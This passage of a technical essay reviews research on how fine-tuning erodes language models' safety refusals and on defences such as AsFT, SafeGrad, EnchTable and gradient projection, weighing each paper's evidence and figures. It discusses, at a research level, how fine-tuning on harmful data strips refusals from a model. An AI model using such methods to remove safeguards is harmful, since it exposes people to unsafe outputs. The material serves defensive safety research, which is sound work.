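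Yang and colleagues explain these results with a "narrow safety basin", a region in which a model can move far along the alignment direction but only a short way in harmful directions. But the alignment direction is only one of billions of dimensions, so penalising movement in all the others is almost the same as penalising distance from the starting weights. (If the formula instead treats the difference as a matrix for each layer, a square matrix of full rank would give no penalty.) An ordinary distance penalty of the same strength would therefore be the most useful control, but the main comparisons don't include one.

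The ablation leaves open whether blocking overlapping updates preserves refusals. Penalising only movement along the alignment direction left unsafe replies frequent, however strong the penalty was. But the cosine between harmful updates and that direction averaged only 0.0006, so the updates had almost no component for the penalty to restrict.

Another version of AsFT comes closer to testing overlap, because it estimates harmful directions by training on harmful data and steers fine-tuning away from them. Averaged across five dataset sizes, it reduced unsafe replies from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT, which restrains nearly all movement, reduced them to 3.2%. Much of AsFT's benefit could therefore come from general restraint, or the harmful directions may have been poorly estimated.

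Restricting updates in general can limit new learning, however. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared a distance penalty with a penalty on the loss over earlier training data. The distance penalty preserved the earlier training but limited new learning more. The earlier data were general instructions rather than refusals, so the experiment concerns forgetting in general.

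They also proved an upper bound on how much performance can be lost by training on old and new data together. The bound is zero if the two datasets share no prompts and the model is flexible enough to fit both. Under those conditions, a customer's harmless data and the developer's refusals needn't conflict, even if their gradients overlap.

### Less drift or less training?

Without safety examples or projection, Kim and colleagues' tuned settings prevented most of the damage to Llama-2-7B and raised its MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89.

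Kim and colleagues lengthened training when they lowered the learning rate, so the improvement doesn't simply come from taking fewer steps. But the tuned models may still have learned less from Dolly. MT-Bench tests general instruction following, which a chat model can already do, so a model that fine-tuning barely changed could score well. It would be more informative to compare runs with the same loss on unseen Dolly examples, much as Rofin and colleagues compared runs with the same training loss.

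Kim and colleagues also proposed keeping a moving average of the weights:

average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

With η at 0.25, unsafe replies fell to 2.7% and the MT-Bench score was 4.33. Raising η to 0.4 eliminated unsafe replies but lowered the score to 3.29.

As written, the formula can't explain these results. With η at 0.25, the original weights would make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. Starting each new step from the average wouldn't help much, since with plain gradient descent it would only shorten each step by a quarter. Averaging with the original weights at every step, which the formula doesn't do, would hold the model near its starting point and fit the results better.

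A simpler experiment did mix in the original weights directly. Averaging them equally with the fine-tuned weights reduced unsafe replies to below 3%, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. A linearised model could behave the same way. If fine-tuning had lowered a refusal margin from 4 to −2, halving the weight change would leave it at 1, and the model would again be more likely to refuse than comply. This would also halve the new learning, but the effect might barely show up in a general test such as MT-Bench.

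These results support the explanation that the safer models were safer because their weights drifted less. Unsafe replies also increased with distance from the original weights. The results don't show that training was lazy, because Kim and colleagues didn't measure the kernel or compare the models with linearised versions. They also don't rule out that the safer models learned less from the new data.

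### A safety vector from linearised training

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, use the NTK to restore safety after fine-tuning rather than to block updates. They train a linearised version of a safe chat model on harmful answers, then reverse the resulting weight change to get a safety vector, which they add to a fine-tuned model with the same architecture. They scale the vector to a tenth of the length of the weight change from fine-tuning, and shrink it further in layers where the main directions of the two overlap.

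EnchTable was applied to three models based on Llama-3-8B and specialised in code, mathematics and medicine. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, then the task score as a percentage. RESTA adds an ordinary safety vector, and TSVM is a general method for merging models.

| Method | Code | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 80.2, 67.4 | 47.1, 59.7 | 8.3, 73.7 |
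| Safe LoRA | 4.8, 53.7 | 57.6, 3.0 | 4.8, 56.9 |
| RESTA | 2.0, 61.6 | 4.2, 44.3 | 23.3, 61.7 |
| TSVM | 1.4, 61.9 | 0.1, 45.0 | 23.9, 62.7 |
| EnchTable, attention layers | 2.9, 63.2 | 0.9, 57.8 | 0.3, 70.1 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward layers | 1.9, 64.4 | 0.6, 59.6 | 0.2, 73.8 |

Three other merging methods (TIES, Model Breadcrumbs and Model Stock) did much worse on at least one task. EnchTable also reduced unsafe replies from 32.4% to 5.4% in a Qwen2.5 coding model and from 64.8% to 15.0% in a Mistral model. Both models' coding scores rose slightly.

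Wu and colleagues allow the specialised models to come from base models without safety training, so some of these results may show safety being added rather than recovered. A separate test is closer to safety erosion. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on code with LoRA, 27.3% of its replies were unsafe. EnchTable reduced this to 5.1%, while the coding score fell only from 60.1% to 59.5%. Safe LoRA left fewer unsafe replies, at 2.7%, but a lower coding score of 58.6%.

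In an ablation on the code model, 63.7% of replies were unsafe with an ordinary safety vector, compared with 2.9% with the linearised one under the same scaling rules. If ordinary training on harmful answers had been lazy, the two vectors should have been nearly the same, so the difference suggests that it wasn't. But RESTA also used an ordinary vector, and 2.0% of the same model's replies were unsafe. The result may therefore depend on how Wu and colleagues trained and scaled their ordinary vector.

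Another result points away from linearity. Unsafe replies fell as the safety vector grew to about 12% of the length of the fine-tuning change, then rose as it grew further. In a linear model, if adding a vector raises a refusal margin, lengthening that vector would raise the margin more. EnchTable therefore shows that linearised training can produce a useful safety vector, but not that real models respond linearly to it.

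### Can safety be separated from useful learning?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that defences like these face a basic limit. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions of the change from base model to chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics problems, harmful answers or a mixture of the two, and kept or removed the part of the update along those directions.

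The alignment directions contained no more of the update's squared length than random directions did, whether the fine-tuning data were useful or harmful. Keeping only the part of the update along the alignment directions generally preserved more of its effect than keeping the part along the same number of random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions affect behaviour strongly in general and aren't specific to safety.

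Ponkshe and colleagues kept only a quarter of the directions in Llama 2 7B's harmful update. The model's harmfulness score was 2.34 out of 5 when they kept alignment directions and 1.91 when they kept random ones, compared with an original score of 1.74. This counts against Yang and colleagues' claim that movement along the alignment direction is largely safe. But it isn't a direct test of AsFT's single direction, because Ponkshe and colleagues kept many directions in each matrix.

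Their published scores also suggest that the alignment directions may be partly specific to safety. In the three largest models, keeping a quarter of the alignment directions raised harmfulness at least 2.6 times as much as keeping a quarter of the random ones, but raised mathematics accuracy at most 1.5 times as much. This evidence is weak because the differences are small and the scores are rounded, and the two smallest models do not show the pattern.

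In the more practical test, on mixed data, the alignment directions had no clear advantage over random ones. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. After projection onto half the directions, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness 2.15, whether the directions came from alignment or were random. Harmful updates also overlapped more with useful updates than with the alignment change.

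These results are strong evidence against using the chat model's largest weight changes as a safety subspace. They are weaker evidence against the kernel account, which implies blocking the directions that refusal margins are most sensitive to. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the largest weight changes may have little to do with refusals.

Projecting after training is also likely to lose more of the new learning than projecting during it. In the earlier two-vector example, the tangent features are (2, 0) for the old input and (cos a, sin a) for the new one, with a = 60 degrees here. If we train on the new input first and then remove the first coordinate of the weight change, we keep only 75% of the new learning. If we remove that coordinate at every step, as orthogonal gradient descent does, the network can fit the new input completely. So the loss of useful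 learning in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments doesn't show that projecting during training would lose as much.

### What a fixed projection can test

SafeGrad and A-GEM recalculate the safety gradient throughout training, so they can work even if the tangent features change. Their success supports the first-order overlap account at each step, but barely tests whether the initial kernel predicts the whole run. A projection calculated once from the original model would test that better.

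*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports success with a fixed projection. The method records the original model's activations on harmful prompts and restricts updates to directions that those activations don't affect. In an ablation, adding the projection lowered the harmful score from 52.0 to 3.6 and accuracy from 28.6% to 28.0%.

This doesn't show that training was lazy either. If a weight change doesn't affect a layer's output for a given prompt, the next layer receives the same input as before. If this holds for every trained layer, the model's outputs on that prompt stay the same however far the weights move. This follows from the network's layered structure and doesn't require a linear approximation. A fixed projection based on the gradients of refusal margins would depend on that approximation, so its success would be better evidence for a fixed kernel.

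If a static projection failed to preserve refusals, the sensitive directions might have rotated during training, as Springer and colleagues warn, but the projection might also have missed important directions from the start. With ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, for instance, SafeGrad left 31.5% of replies unsafe when it trained on fixed refusals and 4.6% when it used the KL penalty. SafeGrad recalculates its projection at every step, so an outdated projection can't explain the difference.

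If a model loses refusals even when overlapping updates are blocked, measuring refusal margins on the stored safety examples would help identify the cause. With a fixed kernel and plain gradient descent, removing each example's margin gradient from the updates would protect its margin, just as orthogonal gradient descent protects stored outputs. If the stored margins held but the model stopped refusing other harmful requests, the safety examples were probably too few or too narrow. If the stored margins fell too, the features may have changed, or the optimiser may have altered the projected steps. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would test whether the optimiser was responsible, and recalculating the margin gradients during training would test whether changing features were.
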